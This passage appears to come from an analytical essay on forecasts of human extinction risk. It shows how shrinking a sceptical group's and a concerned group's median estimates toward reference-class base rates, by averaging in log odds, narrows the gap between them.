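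This unreliability affects shrinkage differently for low and high estimates. The sceptics' first estimates ranged from 3% down to one in a billion, while the concerned group's ranged from 4% to 65%. In log odds, the sceptics' range is more than four times as wide. If the spread mostly reflects error, a reader who shrinks in log odds should give the lowest estimates less weight than the high ones. Averaging raw percentages hides this problem, because one sceptic's 3% estimate accounted for half of that group's 0.54% average.

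### Shrinking 20% and 0.12%

The table shows the results of shrinking the collaboration's two final medians towards two of these classes by averaging in log odds. The classes are dangerous technologies, at 1%, and large mammals in Africa, at 20%, which is the lowest of the continental figures.

| Reference class | Weight on the raw estimate | 20% becomes | 0.12% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technologies (1%) | 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.35% |
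| Dangerous technologies (1%) | 0.8 | 12% | 0.18% |
| Large mammals in Africa (20%) | 0.5 | 20% | 1.7% |
| Large mammals in Africa (20%) | 0.8 | 20% | 0.35% |

The low estimate rises in every row, because both base rates are above it. Replacing the African figure with North America's 4% per century would also raise it, to 0.7% at equal weights. Only a class with a base rate below 0.12% would lower it. Natural extinction, at 0.009%, would cut it to 0.03%, but that class leaves out man-made dangers. A list of 1,000 harmless technologies, at 0.1%, would leave it almost unchanged.

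Before giving these estimates, however, the concerned group had already considered extinct species, and the sceptics had already considered technologies that did not end the world. To avoid counting the same class twice, a reader could shrink each group's estimate only towards the class that the other group emphasised. If the original estimate and the class get equal weight, the concerned group's 20% becomes 4.8% and the sceptics' 0.12% becomes 1.7%, which reduces the ratio between them from 167 to less than 3. If the original estimate gets a weight of 0.8, the results are 12% and 0.35%, and the ratio is still 34.
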